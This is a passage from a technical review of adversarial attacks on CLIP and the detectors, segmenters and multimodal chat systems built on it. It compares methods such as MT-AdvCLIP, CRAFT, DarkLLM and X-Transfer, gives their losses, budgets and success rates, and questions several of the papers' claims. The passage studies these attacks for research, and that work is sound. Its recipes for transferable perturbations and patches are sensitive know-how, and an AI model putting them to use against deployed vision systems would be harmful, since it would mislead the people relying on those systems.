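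The other three baselines come from earlier work. *Towards Adversarial Attack on Vision-Language Pre-training Models* (Zhang, Yi and Sang, 2022) introduced Co-Attack, which changes the image and its caption together. *Set-level Guidance Attack* (2023) extended this with SGA, which matches each image with a set of captions instead of one. Liu and colleagues present the third, Dispersion Amplification (2021), as a multi-task attack for models that share a backbone. They don't say which model they computed it on, but it was probably the detector, because the scores are very close to those of PGD on DenseCLIP.

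Co-Attack is at a disadvantage in this comparison because DenseCLIP never receives the changed caption. *Set-level Guidance Attack* shows how much Co-Attack depends on the caption. With perturbations computed on ALBEF, another image-text model, changing only the image succeeded in 75.5% of image-to-text retrievals on ALBEF itself but in only 7.2% on a CLIP Vision Transformer. On CLIP, changing only the text succeeded in 21.0%, and changing both succeeded in 23.6%. So it is unsurprising that Co-Attack did no better than plain PGD on the detector.

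The 15.8% for PGD from CLIP to DenseCLIP is the most relevant figure for inherited weakness, and it is low. Fine-tuning DenseCLIP's image encoder may have removed part of the weakness. Another possible cause is that PGD attacked CLIP's output and not its intermediate features. A third is image size, because detectors of this kind usually process much larger pictures than the 224 by 224 that CLIP's ResNet-50 expects. Liu and colleagues don't explain how they carried a perturbation from one size to the other. Random resizing made a large difference to PRM, so a mismatch in scale could account for much of the weak transfer.

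### Six units for the derivative, two for CLIP

MT-AdvCLIP attacks the models one after the other and adds the two perturbations. It first runs PGD on the derivative's own task loss with three quarters of the budget:

$$\delta_{\text{task}}=\arg\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le 6/255}\ \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}\big(f_{\text{task}}(x+\delta),\,y\big)$$

Here $f_{\text{task}}$ is the detector or segmentation model and *y* the correct boxes or regions. The second stage keeps this perturbation in the image and spends the remaining 2/255 on CLIP:

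$$\delta_{\text{clip}}=\arg\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le 2/255}\ \sum_i p_i\log\frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

The sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. CLIP gives candidate text *i* a probability of $p_i$ on the clean image and $q_i$ on the image with both perturbations. Suppose CLIP gives three captions probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 on the clean image. If an attack swaps the first and last, the divergence is 0.6 × log 7, or about 1.17. Swapping only the second and third gives about 0.07. Maximising the divergence therefore mainly takes probability away from the caption that CLIP originally ranked highest.

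The CLIP stage needs a list of candidate texts, but the correct one doesn't have to be identified. It also benefits from coming second, because the divergence, like cosine similarity, has a zero gradient at the clean image, and the task perturbation has already moved the image away from that point.

Each stage takes ten steps of 2/255, so a single step can use the CLIP stage's whole perturbation allowance. Liu and colleagues justify the uneven split by arguing that detection and segmentation losses give detailed local gradients and need a larger share, whereas a small perturbation is enough to defeat CLIP. Their abstract mentions a "task-aware feature aggregation loss", but the method they describe has no feature-level loss, and both stages attack a model's output.

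With this split, MT-AdvCLIP reached an ASR of 78.8% on DenseCLIP's detection and 99.5% on CLIP's retrieval. It reached 74.9% on ZegCLIP's segmentation and 91.7% on retrieval by a CLIP model with the same ViT-B/16 design.

### Budget, split and order

The next table shows how the result depends on the two allowances, in units of 1/255. In every case the attack on the derivative came first.

| Derivative + CLIP | DenseCLIP detection | CLIP ResNet-50 retrieval | ZegCLIP segmentation | CLIP ViT-B/16 retrieval |
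|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 + 2 | 15.4% | 99.8% | 52.5% | 93.4% |
| 2 + 4 | 43.8% | 97.4% | 49.4% | 99.3% |
| 4 + 2 | 64.2% | 97.5% | 65.9% | 91.3% |
| 2 + 6 | 40.0% | 99.4% | 45.8% | 99.3% |
| 4 + 4 | 45.8% | 99.1% | 62.9% | 98.7% |
| 6 + 2 | 78.8% | 99.5% | 74.9% | 91.7% |

CLIP's retrieval failed almost completely at every setting, so the way the noise budget is split mainly affects the derivative. Extra noise for CLIP usually weakened the attack on the derivative. With the derivative's budget fixed at 4, raising CLIP's from 2 to 4 lowered the ASR on detection from 64.2% to 45.8%, even though the total budget grew. On ZegCLIP, the same change led to a drop of only three points.

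One result does not fit this pattern. With the detector's allowance fixed at 2, raising CLIP's from 2 to 4 increased the ASR on detection from 15.4% to 43.8%. Liu and colleagues don't comment on the jump. CLIP's perturbation may also harm the detector at that size, but then the further increase to 6 should have raised the ASR again, and it didn't. In any case, the attack did little to DenseCLIP at a total budget of 4/255.

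A separate experiment reversed the order of the stages. With a perturbation budget of 6/255 for the detector and 2/255 for CLIP, attacking the detector first gave 89.8% on detection and 99.4% on retrieval, while attacking CLIP first gave 98.0% on detection and 14.5% on retrieval. When the budgets were swapped, the order made little difference, with detection rates of 60.7% and 58.5% and retrieval above 98% in both orders.

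Liu and colleagues conclude that perturbations from dense prediction survive later additions better because these tasks capture richer information about the image. The results also fit a simpler explanation based on order and size. PGD in the second stage can adjust for the first perturbation, but the first stage is run without the second perturbation present. CLIP's small perturbation works when it is added last, because 2/255 is enough to make CLIP fail, but when it is added first, it is overwhelmed by noise three times as large that was optimized without regard to CLIP. The larger perturbation survives in either order. Separating the two explanations would require comparing perturbations of equal size in both orders, and the experiment has no 4 + 4 setting.

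This experiment's results are also inconsistent with the rest of the paper. The detection figure is 89.8% here and 78.8% in the main comparison, although the budget, split and order are the same. For the 2 + 6 split, the two figures are 60.7% and 40.0%. Joint optimisation has a retrieval ASR of 0.0% in one place and 15.7% in the other. Liu and colleagues give no explanation, such as a different sample of images. These differences of 11 to 21 points are as large as many of the effects being compared, so the ranking of similar splits is uncertain. The contrast between 99.4% and 14.5% on retrieval is too large for these differences to matter.

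### What the success rates measure

MT-AdvCLIP computes gradients on both models and is tested on the same two. Its results, 78.8% on detection with DenseCLIP and 99.5% on retrieval with CLIP, are therefore white-box results and don't measure transfer. A white-box attack on DenseCLIP alone reaches 100%, so including CLIP lowers the detection result by about 21 points but makes retrieval fail almost completely. In the main table, only the single-model attacks measure transfer, and none exceeds 21.7% on the other model.

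The abstract nevertheless presents the method as improving transfer and reports that perturbations from fine-grained tasks often transfer better than those from coarse-grained ones. The main comparison shows the opposite pattern, with 9.0% from DenseCLIP to CLIP and 15.8% from CLIP to DenseCLIP. The two rates come from different tasks and scores, so they don't prove that CLIP is the better surrogate, but they don't support the abstract's claim either. Later in the paper, Liu and colleagues call attacks on the derivatives largely ineffective against the original CLIP and suggest that such attacks overfit to task features such as bounding boxes.

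The MT-AdvCLIP paper also claims to improve the average attack success rate (ASR) by more than 39%. In the main comparison, MT-AdvCLIP averages 89.15% over the two tasks, about 28 percentage points more than the best baseline, SGA, at 60.8%. The claimed figure instead matches the gain over joint optimisation in the experiment on order, where joint optimisation's rates of 100% and 0.0% average 50%.

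If the attacker needs both models to fail, the lower of the two success rates matters more than their average. PGD on CLIP averages 57.8% while leaving the detector almost intact. MT-AdvCLIP's lower rate is 78.8%, against 21.7% for SGA, which is a larger lead than its paper claims. Liu and colleagues scored each task separately, so these figures don't give the share of images on which both models fail.

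### Gradient conflict or unequal gradients

Liu and colleagues blame the failure of joint optimisation on gradient conflict, in which the pixel change that most harms one model does little harm to the other or even helps it. They write that the two gradients often point in different directions and that the detector's gradient dominates. However, they infer the conflict from the attack's results and do not report the gradients' sizes or the angle between them.

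*Common Knowledge Learning for Generating Transferable Adversarial Examples* (2023) measured how often the gradients of different models conflict, though not on CLIP. It counts two gradients as conflicting when their dot product is negative. On the CIFAR-10 test set, the gradients of VGG-16, an older convolutional network, conflicted with those of three models of other designs on 45%, 52% and 50% of images. Two unrelated directions have a negative dot product half of the time, so these results suggest that the gradients were largely unrelated rather than opposed. None of these models was derived from another, so the gradients of CLIP and its derivatives should agree at least somewhat more often.

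*Generating Adversarial Examples with Task Oriented Multi-Objective Optimization* (2023) reports the cosine similarity between the gradients of each pair of models in an ensemble and tracks the size of each gradient during the attack. Both measurements are necessary because one gradient can dominate another without opposing it.

Suppose the detector's gradient and CLIP's are perpendicular, with entries that vary independently and follow a bell curve. If the two gradients are the same size, a step along the sign of their sum achieves about 71% of the possible first-order gain on each loss. If the detector's gradient is ten times larger, the step achieves 99.5% on the detector and only 10% on CLIP. This resembles the result of joint optimisation, even though the two gradients don't oppose each other. A large difference in size is plausible because a detector's loss adds up separate errors for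 class names, boxes and masks.

Rescaling each gradient to the same L1 norm before adding them would test this with little extra computation, but Liu and colleagues did not try it. If rescaled joint optimisation matched MT-AdvCLIP, the two stages would be unnecessary. Alternating between the models at every step would also keep one from dominating, since a sign step ignores the size of a gradient. *Sibling-Attack* (2023), an attack on face recognition, does roughly this with two related tasks, adding a small share of the other task's earlier gradients to each update to stop the perturbation swinging back and forth.

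MT-AdvCLIP's success is evidence against a strong conflict between attacking CLIP and attacking the detector. If every pixel change that harmed CLIP helped the detector, no perturbation of 8/255 could damage both so much.

### Two further controls

The study also lacks a feature-level attack computed on CLIP alone. PRM removed most of the segmentation score of several systems with frozen CLIP encoders, without using those systems' gradients. ZegCLIP's encoder is frozen too, so a similar attack on CLIP's public ViT-B/16 might match the 74.9% that MT-AdvCLIP achieved with full access to ZegCLIP. It would be much more useful to an attacker because it wouldn't require that access. Liu and colleagues report no single-model attacks for ZegCLIP, not even PGD on CLIP. Their transfer results therefore cover the derivative with a fine-tuned encoder but not the one that keeps CLIP's original weights,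 which should have inherited more of CLIP's vulnerability.

The remaining control is to test the perturbation on a third model, also derived from CLIP, that wasn't used to compute it. For example, an attacker could compute a perturbation on CLIP and DenseCLIP's detector, then test it on ZegCLIP or LLaVA. If it did more damage there than a perturbation computed on CLIP alone, attacking a second model would have helped to find weaknesses that CLIP's derivatives share. Without such a test, it remains possible that MT-AdvCLIP simply fitted two separate attacks into one perturbation budget.

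### Four tasks in one model

Research on other multi-task models has produced a stricter measure of joint success. *One Object, Multiple Lies* (Zhao, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) studies unified vision-language models, which use the same weights for every task and perform whichever task the instruction specifies. An attacker may not know which instruction will accompany the image, so the perturbation should work for all of them.

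Their benchmark, CrossVLAD, contains 3,000 COCO images, each with an object that the attacker tries to change into a particular other one, such as a cat into a dog. The model performs four tasks on each perturbed image:

- In captioning, the attack succeeds if the caption mentions the dog and not the cat.
- In detection, the model must report a dog where the cat is.
- In region categorisation, the model receives the cat's box and must name it a dog.
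- In localisation, the model must respond to a request for a dog with a box around the cat.

The main score is the share of images on which the attack succeeds at all four.

Their attack, CRAFT, works on the image encoder's features for the patches that cover the object. It maximises their similarity to the text vector of the new class and minimises their similarity to the vectors of other classes. The loss is

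$$\max\big(0,\ \mathrm{sim}(F_R,E_{\text{neg}})-\mathrm{sim}(F_R,E_{\text{pos}})+\tau\big)$$

where $F_R$ holds the object's features, $E_{\text{pos}}$ is the text vector of the new class, $E_{\text{neg}}$ those of the original and other classes, and τ a margin of 0.9. The attack stops gaining only when the new class leads by the full margin.

Zhao and colleagues compared CRAFT with attacks on each task's own loss. The table gives success rates in percent on Florence-2, a unified model from Microsoft, at a budget of 16/255.

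| Loss attacked | Captioning | Detection | Region categorisation | Localisation | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Captioning | 93.5 | 24.1 | 34.6 | 29.6 | 21.3 |
| Detection | 45.1 | 82.7 | 68.3 | 51.8 | 31.6 |
| Region categorisation | 52.3 | 54.8 | 70.3 | 72.4 | 42.0 |
| Localisation | 24.4 | 25.7 | 27.7 | 73.6 | 15.3 |
| CRAFT | 76.5 | 56.5 | 84.9 | 64.9 | 47.1 |

Here the detection attack transfers better to captioning than the captioning attack does to detection, which fits the claim in Liu and colleagues' abstract. But localisation is also a fine-grained task, and attacks on its loss transferred worst. The two losses whose attacks transferred best both require the model to name an object in a given place. Transfer may therefore depend more on what the loss measures than on how fine-grained the task is.

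If CRAFT's successes on the four tasks were independent, it would succeed on all four for about 24% of images. The actual share is nearly twice that. This could mean that the attack changes one representation of the object that all the tasks use, although some objects are easier to change than others, which would also make the successes overlap more.

Most of the attack's success comes from restricting it to the object's patches. When the attack used features from the whole image instead, its success rate for all four tasks fell to 15.0%. Keeping the restriction but omitting the text vectors of the other classes lowered the rate only to 46.0%.

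CRAFT also succeeded on all four tasks for 28.6% of images on OFA and 48.5% on UnifiedIO-2, two other unified models. The UnifiedIO-2 figure can't be right as published. Combined with the 65.2% of images on which CRAFT succeeded on at least three tasks, it implies an average of at least 2.44 successes per image, but the success rates for the four tasks add up to only 2.40.

The attacker used the target model's gradients in all these tests except a trial on OpenAI's GPT-4V, which misidentified cats as dogs in a few images perturbed using Florence-2. Zhao and colleagues describe that trial as preliminary and give no success rate.

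A follow-up leaves the question of transfer open. Lin, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Two Sides of the Same Coin* (not the 2020 paper of the same name), keep a population of perturbations for each image, improve each one with gradient steps, then select the best and recombine them. On Florence-2, the share of images that failed all four tasks was 0.8% at a budget of 4/255, 26.3% at 8/255 and 44.1% at 16/255, and barely higher at 32/255. CRAFT's original result at 16/255 was slightly above 44.1%. Lin and colleagues report only 35.5% for CRAFT, although their main comparison uses twice that budget.

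They state that they generated the perturbations on Florence-2 and tested transfer to OFA and UnifiedIO-2. If so, their 51.0% on UnifiedIO-2 would be a remarkable black-box result, higher than the 44.3% on Florence-2 itself. But the baseline figures in the same table are identical to Zhao and colleagues' white-box figures, so UnifiedIO-2 may not have been an unseen model.

### A joint attack on unseen models

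*DarkLLM* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides a clearer test on models not used to build the attack. Its attack uses a small language model trained to turn a written instruction into a vector. The instruction might be to make a segmentation model and a vision-language model fail at the same time. A generator then produces a perturbation from this vector and random noise. The generator does not take the image as input, so the perturbation is universal.

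For untargeted attacks, Sun and colleagues trained the system on 16 separately trained CLIP models and two versions of SAM, the Segment Anything Model. SAM, from Meta, outlines whatever object a user marks with a point or a box, and it is not built from CLIP. The CLIP loss is the cosine similarity between the vectors of the clean and perturbed images. The SAM loss pushes every pixel of the predicted outline towards "background", for several points and boxes at once. They chose a classification loss for SAM because the more common mean squared error made the perturbation fit the feature magnitudes of one SAM encoder, so it transferred poorly to others.

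The attack jointly optimises a sum of such losses with adjusted weights. The targets include OpenAI's original CLIP models and SAM2, a newer version of SAM, none of which were used to compute gradients. The averages below come from the published results on four classification datasets and three segmentation datasets, with boxes as prompts for segmentation.

| Perturbation | Budget | ASR on OpenAI's CLIP models | ASR on SAM2 |
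|---|---|---|---|
| DarkLLM, for CLIP only | 12/255 | 66% | |
| DarkLLM, for SAM only | 10/255 | | 32% |
| DarkLLM, for both | 12/255 | 51% | 25% |
| Universal perturbation of Huang and colleagues, CLIP only | 12/255 | 67% | 4% |

Combining the attacks weakened them by about 16 points on CLIP and 7 on SAM2, so a weighted joint objective can attack both models without giving up on either. However, training a generator for many epochs is very different from running ten steps of PGD, so the result doesn't show that reweighting alone would fix the joint attack on CLIP and DenseCLIP.

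A perturbation computed only on CLIP models did almost nothing to SAM2 (last row), so the joint perturbation's success there must come from the SAM loss. One perturbation can evidently defeat two models that share few weaknesses. For MT-AdvCLIP, this means that if the attacker used gradients from both CLIP and DenseCLIP, damage to both doesn't prove that DenseCLIP inherited a weakness from CLIP.

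Sun and colleagues also write that the single perturbation transfers to commercial chat systems. Their figures for those systems are identical to those they report elsewhere for targeted attacks, which use a different generator and a budget of 16/255, so the figures don't show that the joint perturbation affects chat systems. SAM-Base is also both a surrogate and a target, although Sun and colleagues describe the two groups as strictly separate. With point prompts on the ADE20K dataset, the segmentation attack lowered mIoU from 50.3 to 2.9 on SAM-Base and from 57.2 to 20.2 on SAM2.

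## Transfer between CLIP models trained separately

Testing attacks made on one CLIP model against another trained separately shows how well they transfer when neither model inherits the other's weights. Published success rates range from under 1% to over 75%.

### How X-Transfer chooses its surrogates

X-Transfer, the universal attack of Huang and colleagues, has the highest rates. It averages its cosine-similarity loss over several encoders from a pool of CLIP models. The loss for each encoder is a single number, so the encoders can differ in design and vector length.

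Running the whole pool at every step would be slow, so the attack uses only *k* encoders at a time. The selection rule comes from the multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler divides plays among slot machines with unknown payouts. Here each encoder is a machine and its payout is the similarity. A high similarity means that the perturbation hasn't yet fooled that encoder. Encoder *i* gets the score

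$$R_i+\sqrt{\frac{2\ln n}{n_i}}$$

where $R_i$ is a running average of its similarities, $n_i$ the number of times the attack has used it, and *n* the total number of selections so far. Each step then works as follows.

1. Add the current perturbation to a random batch of 1,024 images.
2. Select the *k* encoders with the highest scores.
3. Compute the average similarity on those encoders, and move every value of the perturbation by 0.5/255 in the direction that lowers it.
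4. Pull any value outside the budget of 12/255 back to its edge.
5. Update $R_i$ and $n_i$ for the encoders used.

Suppose the attack has made 400 selections. One encoder has an average similarity of 0.6 after 100 uses and scores 0.95. Another has an average of 0.4 after 20 uses and scores 1.17. The attack picks the second encoder because its average is less certain, even though the perturbation already fools it better. As the uses add up, the second term of the score shrinks and the attack more often selects the encoders that are hardest to fool.

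The attack makes one pass through ImageNet, which takes about 1,250 steps. Huang and colleagues used pools of 16, 32 and 64 encoders, with *k* set to 4, 8 and 16.

### Results on nine unseen encoders

Huang and colleagues tested the perturbations on nine encoders outside the pools. Five are OpenAI's (two ResNets and three Vision Transformers), and the other four are Vision Transformers trained with SigLIP, CLIPA, MetaCLIP and EVA-CLIP. The table gives the ASR in percent, averaged over the nine encoders. Retrieval is from image to text on COCO.

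| Perturbation computed on | CIFAR-10 | STL-10 | ImageNet | Average of eight classification datasets | Retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One CLIP encoder | 72.7 | 19.2 | 31.2 | 48.4 | 42.3 |
| Pool of 16 | 86.6 | 46.8 | 56.0 | 69.2 | 63.7 |
| Pool of 32 | 86.9 | 50.4 | 62.8 | 73.6 | 70.1 |
| Pool of 64 | 87.6 | 57.1 | 63.4 | 75.6 | 71.8 |
| Three ImageNet classifiers (Meta-UAP) | 79.3 | 25.9 | 30.9 | 50.8 | 42.5 |
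| One CLIP encoder (AdvCLIP) | 0.9 | 0.2 | 2.5 | 3.1 | 8.1 |

With the largest pool, one fixed pattern removed about three quarters of the accuracy of encoders that were not used to compute it. A similar success rate against a derivative would therefore not by itself be evidence that the derivative inherited the vulnerability. AdvCLIP's universal attack was very effective against the encoder used to compute it but had almost no effect on these encoders.

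Meta-UAP, an older method, computes a universal perturbation on three convolutional classifiers trained on ImageNet labels rather than captions. Its perturbation did slightly more damage than the one from a single CLIP encoder. An average ASR of about 50% at this budget therefore requires neither CLIP's weights nor its training method. The further gain from the pools may come from weaknesses that CLIP models share, or from using more surrogates. The comparison doesn't include a pool of 16 ImageNet classifiers, which would help distinguish these explanations, or random noise at 12/255.

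The averages depend heavily on datasets of small pictures. CIFAR-10 and STL-10 have almost the same ten classes, but the perturbation from one encoder succeeded on 72.7% of CIFAR-10 and 19.2% of STL-10. CIFAR-10's pictures are 32 pixels wide and STL-10's are 96, so after enlargement to 224 the CIFAR-10 pictures have less fine detail to compete with the perturbation. Without CIFAR-10 and two other datasets of mostly small pictures, CIFAR-100 and GTSRB (traffic signs), the average ASR is 31% for one encoder and 66% for the pool of 64. The improvement from using a pool is therefore larger on ordinary photographs than in the overall averages.

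### What the pool contributes

Huang and colleagues' ablation does not support their claim that the bandit's reward is the primary driver of the attack's success. Average ASR was 48.4% with one encoder, 66.9% with encoders chosen at random from the pool of 16, and 69.2% with encoders chosen by the bandit rule, so random choice achieved about nine tenths of the improvement. The practical benefit of using a few encoders at a time is speed. Using one encoder per step took 0.3 GPU days (days of computing on one graphics processor) and worked about as well as using all 16, which took 8.0.

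A pool helps only with a suitable loss. ETU, an earlier universal attack on CLIP, uses a more specialised loss that combines global and local features. It averaged 49.8% with a single ViT-B/16 as surrogate. When Huang and colleagues used ETU's loss with their pool of 16, the average was 48.2%, about 21 points lower than with their plain cosine loss on the same pool.

The pools are also less varied than their encoder counts suggest. Judging by the checkpoint names, the pool of 32 includes three pairs of snapshots from successive epochs of the same training run. The larger pools also contain a higher share of Transformers, so their composition changes along with their size. In a version of the attack that uses a visible patch, average ASR rose from 49.9% with 16 encoders to 96.0% with 64, but Huang and colleagues also cut the penalty on the patch's size by two-thirds, which allows a larger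 patch.

Similar training data may explain part of the transfer. The perturbations look like buildings mixed with meaningless lettering. When Huang and colleagues used four CLIP encoders fine-tuned on aerial imagery, the perturbations looked like aerial imagery, whether they were optimised on ImageNet photographs or on aerial pictures. Their appearance seems to come from what the encoders learned rather than from the pictures used in the attack. This fits the hypothesis of Ilyas and colleagues that models trained on similar data learn similar non-robust features, although the evidence is only how a few perturbations look.

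OpenAI's ViT-L/14 assigned 99.2% of the perturbed CIFAR-100 pictures to the class "ray", a kind of fish, and 30.7% of the scenes in another dataset, SUN397, to "cheese factory". On the small CIFAR-100 pictures, the encoder evidently responds to the added pattern almost regardless of what the picture shows.

Separately trained encoders also aren't necessarily fully independent of OpenAI's CLIP. Several encoders in the pools were trained on LAION, whose makers used CLIP to filter its image-text pairs. CLIP could therefore have influenced what these encoders learned, even though they didn't inherit its weights.

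### Open chat systems

Huang and colleagues also applied the perturbations to four openly released systems that combine an image encoder with a language model. The table gives the ASR in percent for the pool of 64, based on CIDEr for captioning and accuracy for question answering.

| System | Image encoder | Captions, COCO | Captions, Flickr30k | Questions, OK-VQA | Questions, VizWiz |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
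| OpenFlamingo | OpenAI ViT-L/14 | 53.3 | 46.8 | 28.3 | 41.7 |
| LLaVA | OpenAI ViT-L/14 | 29.6 | 24.7 | 31.5 | 40.3 |
| BLIP-2 | EVA-CLIP ViT-G/14 | 64.1 | 52.8 | 53.7 | 67.3 |
| MiniGPT-4 | EVA-CLIP ViT-G/14 | 28.6 | 25.7 | 17.6 | 4.0 |

BLIP-2 and MiniGPT-4 use the same encoder, yet BLIP-2 lost more than twice as much of its caption score, so the encoder alone doesn't determine the damage. The connector, language model or image size may account for the difference. The attack stretches its 224-pixel pattern to 364 pixels for BLIP-2 and 448 for MiniGPT-4, which makes the pattern coarser in MiniGPT-4.

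MiniGPT-4's result on VizWiz, a set of photographs and questions from blind people, is an outlier that Huang and colleagues don't explain. The pool of 16 had an ASR of 6.5%, compared with 4.0% for the pool of 64. TRM-UAP, an older attack computed on an ImageNet classifier, was higher than both at 8.7%.

Huang and colleagues describe these tests as strictly black-box because no pool contained any of the systems' encoders. However, the pool of 64 includes EVA01-G/14-plus, a close relative of the encoder in BLIP-2 and MiniGPT-4, and the two encoders may have started from the same pre-trained weights. In the digit experiment of Zhang, Song and colleagues, a common ancestor increased transfer between two models. LLaVA and OpenFlamingo are a better test of black-box transfer because they use OpenAI's ViT-L/14, and no pool contained any version of it. An attacker can therefore harm these derivatives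 without having their encoders' weights. Huang and colleagues don't report a universal perturbation computed on ViT-L/14 with the same loss, so their results don't show how much more harm an attacker could do with the weights.

Huang and colleagues also ran a targeted version of the attack with ten chosen sentences, such as "A great white shark flying over a bridge". With the pool of 64, the nine CLIP encoders matched 80.4% of images to the chosen sentence when it was one of the available classes.

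The targeted version lowered COCO caption scores more than the untargeted one on three of the four systems, although targeted attacks are usually harder. Its ASR was higher on OpenFlamingo (70.7% versus 53.3%), LLaVA (45.9% versus 29.6%) and MiniGPT-4 (40.2% versus 28.6%), but lower on BLIP-2 (52.2% versus 64.1%). Pulling images towards one sentence may therefore transfer better than pushing them away from their original vectors. The captions only partly followed the chosen sentence. Their BLEU-4 scores, which measure shared word sequences on a scale of 0 to 100, were between 11 and 18.

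### Proxy adversarial robustness

Fu, Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Proxy Robustness in Vision Language Models is Effortlessly Transferable*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion about transfer between CLIP models. They computed perturbations on each of four CLIP models (ViT-B/32, ViT-B/16, ResNet-50 and ResNet-101) with ten steps of PGD, then tested them on the other three. At a budget of 1/255, the targets kept most of their accuracy on eight classification datasets. ViT-B/32, for example, lost no more than 20% on several of them. The Transformers were more robust than the ResNets.

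Fu and colleagues call this "proxy adversarial robustness" because their defence uses an ordinary CLIP model, instead of a specially hardened one, to teach another model. The name could mislead, since the effect is weak transfer and the models have no general resistance to attack. When PGD attacked ViT-B/32 using the model's own gradients at the same budget, the model's average accuracy over 16 datasets fell from 59.9% to 17.4%.

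Combining two different CLIP models also offers little protection. An ordinary ensemble of ViT-B/16 and ViT-B/32 averaged only 18.1% accuracy under attack. If the attack used both models' gradients, as is usual when testing an ensemble, then perturbations of 1/255 that fool the ensemble are easy to find, but PGD on one model doesn't find them.

Fu and colleagues found that the resistance persisted at larger budgets. With perturbations computed on ViT-B/32 at 4/255 and 8/255, the other models kept at least 75% of their clean accuracy, an ASR of at most 25%.

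### How much of the transfer comes from the caption

Papers often report much higher transfer at small budgets for attacks on image-text models that change both the image and the text. *On Success and Simplicity* (Ren, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reassessed these attacks with an image budget of 2/255 and one replaced word per caption. The table shows transfer between a CLIP Vision Transformer and a convolutional CLIP model, measured as the percentage of correct image-to-text matches on Flickr30k that no longer ranked first after the attack.

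| Attack | Input changed | Transformer to convolutional | Convolutional to Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | image | 5.75 | 0.74 |
| BERT-Attack | caption | 30.40 | 27.12 |
| Co-Attack | both | 32.95 | 27.61 |
| SGA | both | 38.44 | 31.53 |
| SA-AET | both | 45.85 | 37.55 |
| SimVLA | both | 55.56 | 50.60 |

Changing only the image had very little effect, which agrees with the results of Fu and colleagues. Changing a single word was almost as effective as changing both the image and the caption with Co-Attack or SGA. The word change does not seem to exploit a weakness of a particular model. BERT-Attack, which uses the language model BERT to suggest replacement words, succeeded slightly less often on the Transformer it was computed on (28.34%) than on the convolutional model (30.40%). The rules limit the number of replaced words but not their meaning, so the new caption may no longer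 describe the picture.

These success rates are therefore a poor guide to how well image-only attacks work, and they are weak evidence about the weaknesses an image encoder inherits.

Ren and colleagues propose an attack called SimVLA. Most earlier attacks changed the caption, then changed the image to move it away from the new caption, and then changed the caption again. Ren and colleagues argue that this last stage overfits the attack to the surrogate. When they removed it from one of these attacks, SGA, the attack separated image and caption slightly less on the surrogate, ALBEF, but its success rate on the CLIP Transformer rose from 32.39% to 35.71%.

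SimVLA therefore omits that stage. It also uses the image to choose which word to replace, and it ignores the caption word least related to the image when attacking the image. Its optimiser is designed to find flat regions of the loss, where a perturbation depends less on the exact shape of the surrogate's loss. Its advantage over SA-AET, the best earlier attack, shrinks as the image perturbation budget grows. For transfer from ALBEF to the CLIP Transformer, the advantage is 14.7 points at 2/255, 8.1 at 8/255 and 0.9 at 16/255.

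### A patch for infrared cameras

An attack on infrared images allows a direct comparison of four separately trained encoders. In *Revealing Physical-World Semantic Vulnerabilities*, Hu, Dong and colleagues (2026) designed a universal patch of curved lines for a person to wear. (They are not the team behind PRM.) They adapted each encoder to infrared images with LoRA, then improved the patch with an evolutionary search that used the encoder's features but no gradients. The search favours patches that move the features of people away from their usual range.

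An attack succeeds when the encoder no longer classifies a person as a person. The table gives the success rate in percent, averaged over patches made with five infrared datasets. OpenCLIP is an open reimplementation of CLIP.

| Patch made on | OpenAI CLIP, ViT-L/14 | OpenCLIP, ViT-B/16 | MetaCLIP, ViT-L/14 | EVA-CLIP, ViT-G/14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI CLIP | 98.2 | 17.8 | 34.0 | 21.8 |
| OpenCLIP | 24.9 | 41.6 | 17.8 | 16.3 |
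| MetaCLIP | 9.0 | 8.5 | 46.7 | 7.8 |
| EVA-CLIP | 16.8 | 12.1 | 22.2 | 55.5 |

The patches averaged 60% on the encoder that guided the search and 17% on the other three. In the infrared study, Hu and colleagues report higher averages because they include the encoder that guided the search. For patches made on OpenAI's CLIP, their averages range from 31.2% to 50.9%, depending on the dataset, but from 8.3% to 34.6% without that encoder.

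Even the 17% may include effects unrelated to transfer. Hu and colleagues adapted a QR-code pattern from earlier work to the same task, and it succeeded on 18% to 23% of images. Any patch also covers part of the person, and the comparison doesn't include a blank patch to measure that effect.

Sharing an architecture didn't reliably improve transfer. The OpenAI and MetaCLIP encoders are both ViT-L/14, yet patches made on OpenAI's transferred to MetaCLIP's at a rate of 34.0%, compared with only 9.0% in the other direction. The matrix can't be used to measure inheritance, because it doesn't include any test of a patch made on an original encoder against that encoder's LoRA-adapted version.

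### Why the success rates differ so much

The most obvious difference between X-Transfer and the experiments of Fu and colleagues is the perturbation budget, which was 12/255 in the former and 1/255 in the latter. Budget can't fully explain the different results, because Fu and colleagues' perturbations still transferred poorly at 8/255.

The number of surrogates matters more and explains much of the apparent contradiction. With one surrogate, X-Transfer's loss gave an average ASR of 31% on the five datasets with larger images, fairly close to the 25% limit implied by Fu and colleagues' results at 8/255. With the pool of 64 surrogates, the average rose to 66%.

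The loss and the optimisation probably matter too. Fu and colleagues attacked an output-level classification loss and optimised separately for each picture. X-Transfer attacks features and optimises one pattern to work on more than a million pictures, so the pattern can't rely on the details of any one picture. That may also make it less dependent on the details of one encoder.

In principle, though, per-image attacks should be at least as strong at the same budget, since an attacker could add the universal pattern to each image. The low rates that Fu and colleagues found therefore come from ordinary PGD rather than from a limit on what an attacker can do. PRM's results suggest the same, since its per-image perturbations at 8/255 transferred well to several systems that probably contained different CLIP weights from the surrogate's.

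Transfer also depends on architecture. Huang and colleagues found that ResNet surrogates did poorly against Vision Transformers, while Transformer surrogates transferred to ResNets. Their comparison included two older universal attacks, C-PGC and ETU. C-PGC averaged 51.6% when computed on CLIP's ViT-B/16 and at most 24.3% on its ResNet-101. ETU averaged 49.8% with the same Transformer and 25.2% with a CLIP ResNet. Seven of the nine targets are Transformers, which favours Transformer surrogates in these averages. But Ren and colleagues' image-only attacks show the same asymmetry, and Fu and colleagues also found Transformers harder to fool.

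Attacks built on convolutional surrogates can transfer to Transformers, so convolution alone doesn't explain the poor results with CLIP's ResNets. All three of Meta-UAP's surrogates are convolutional, and they averaged 50.8% against mostly Transformer targets. PRM's ConvNeXt-L surrogate also severely damaged several Transformer-based systems. The cause may lie in those ResNets or in the attacks that used them, and none of these studies separates the two.

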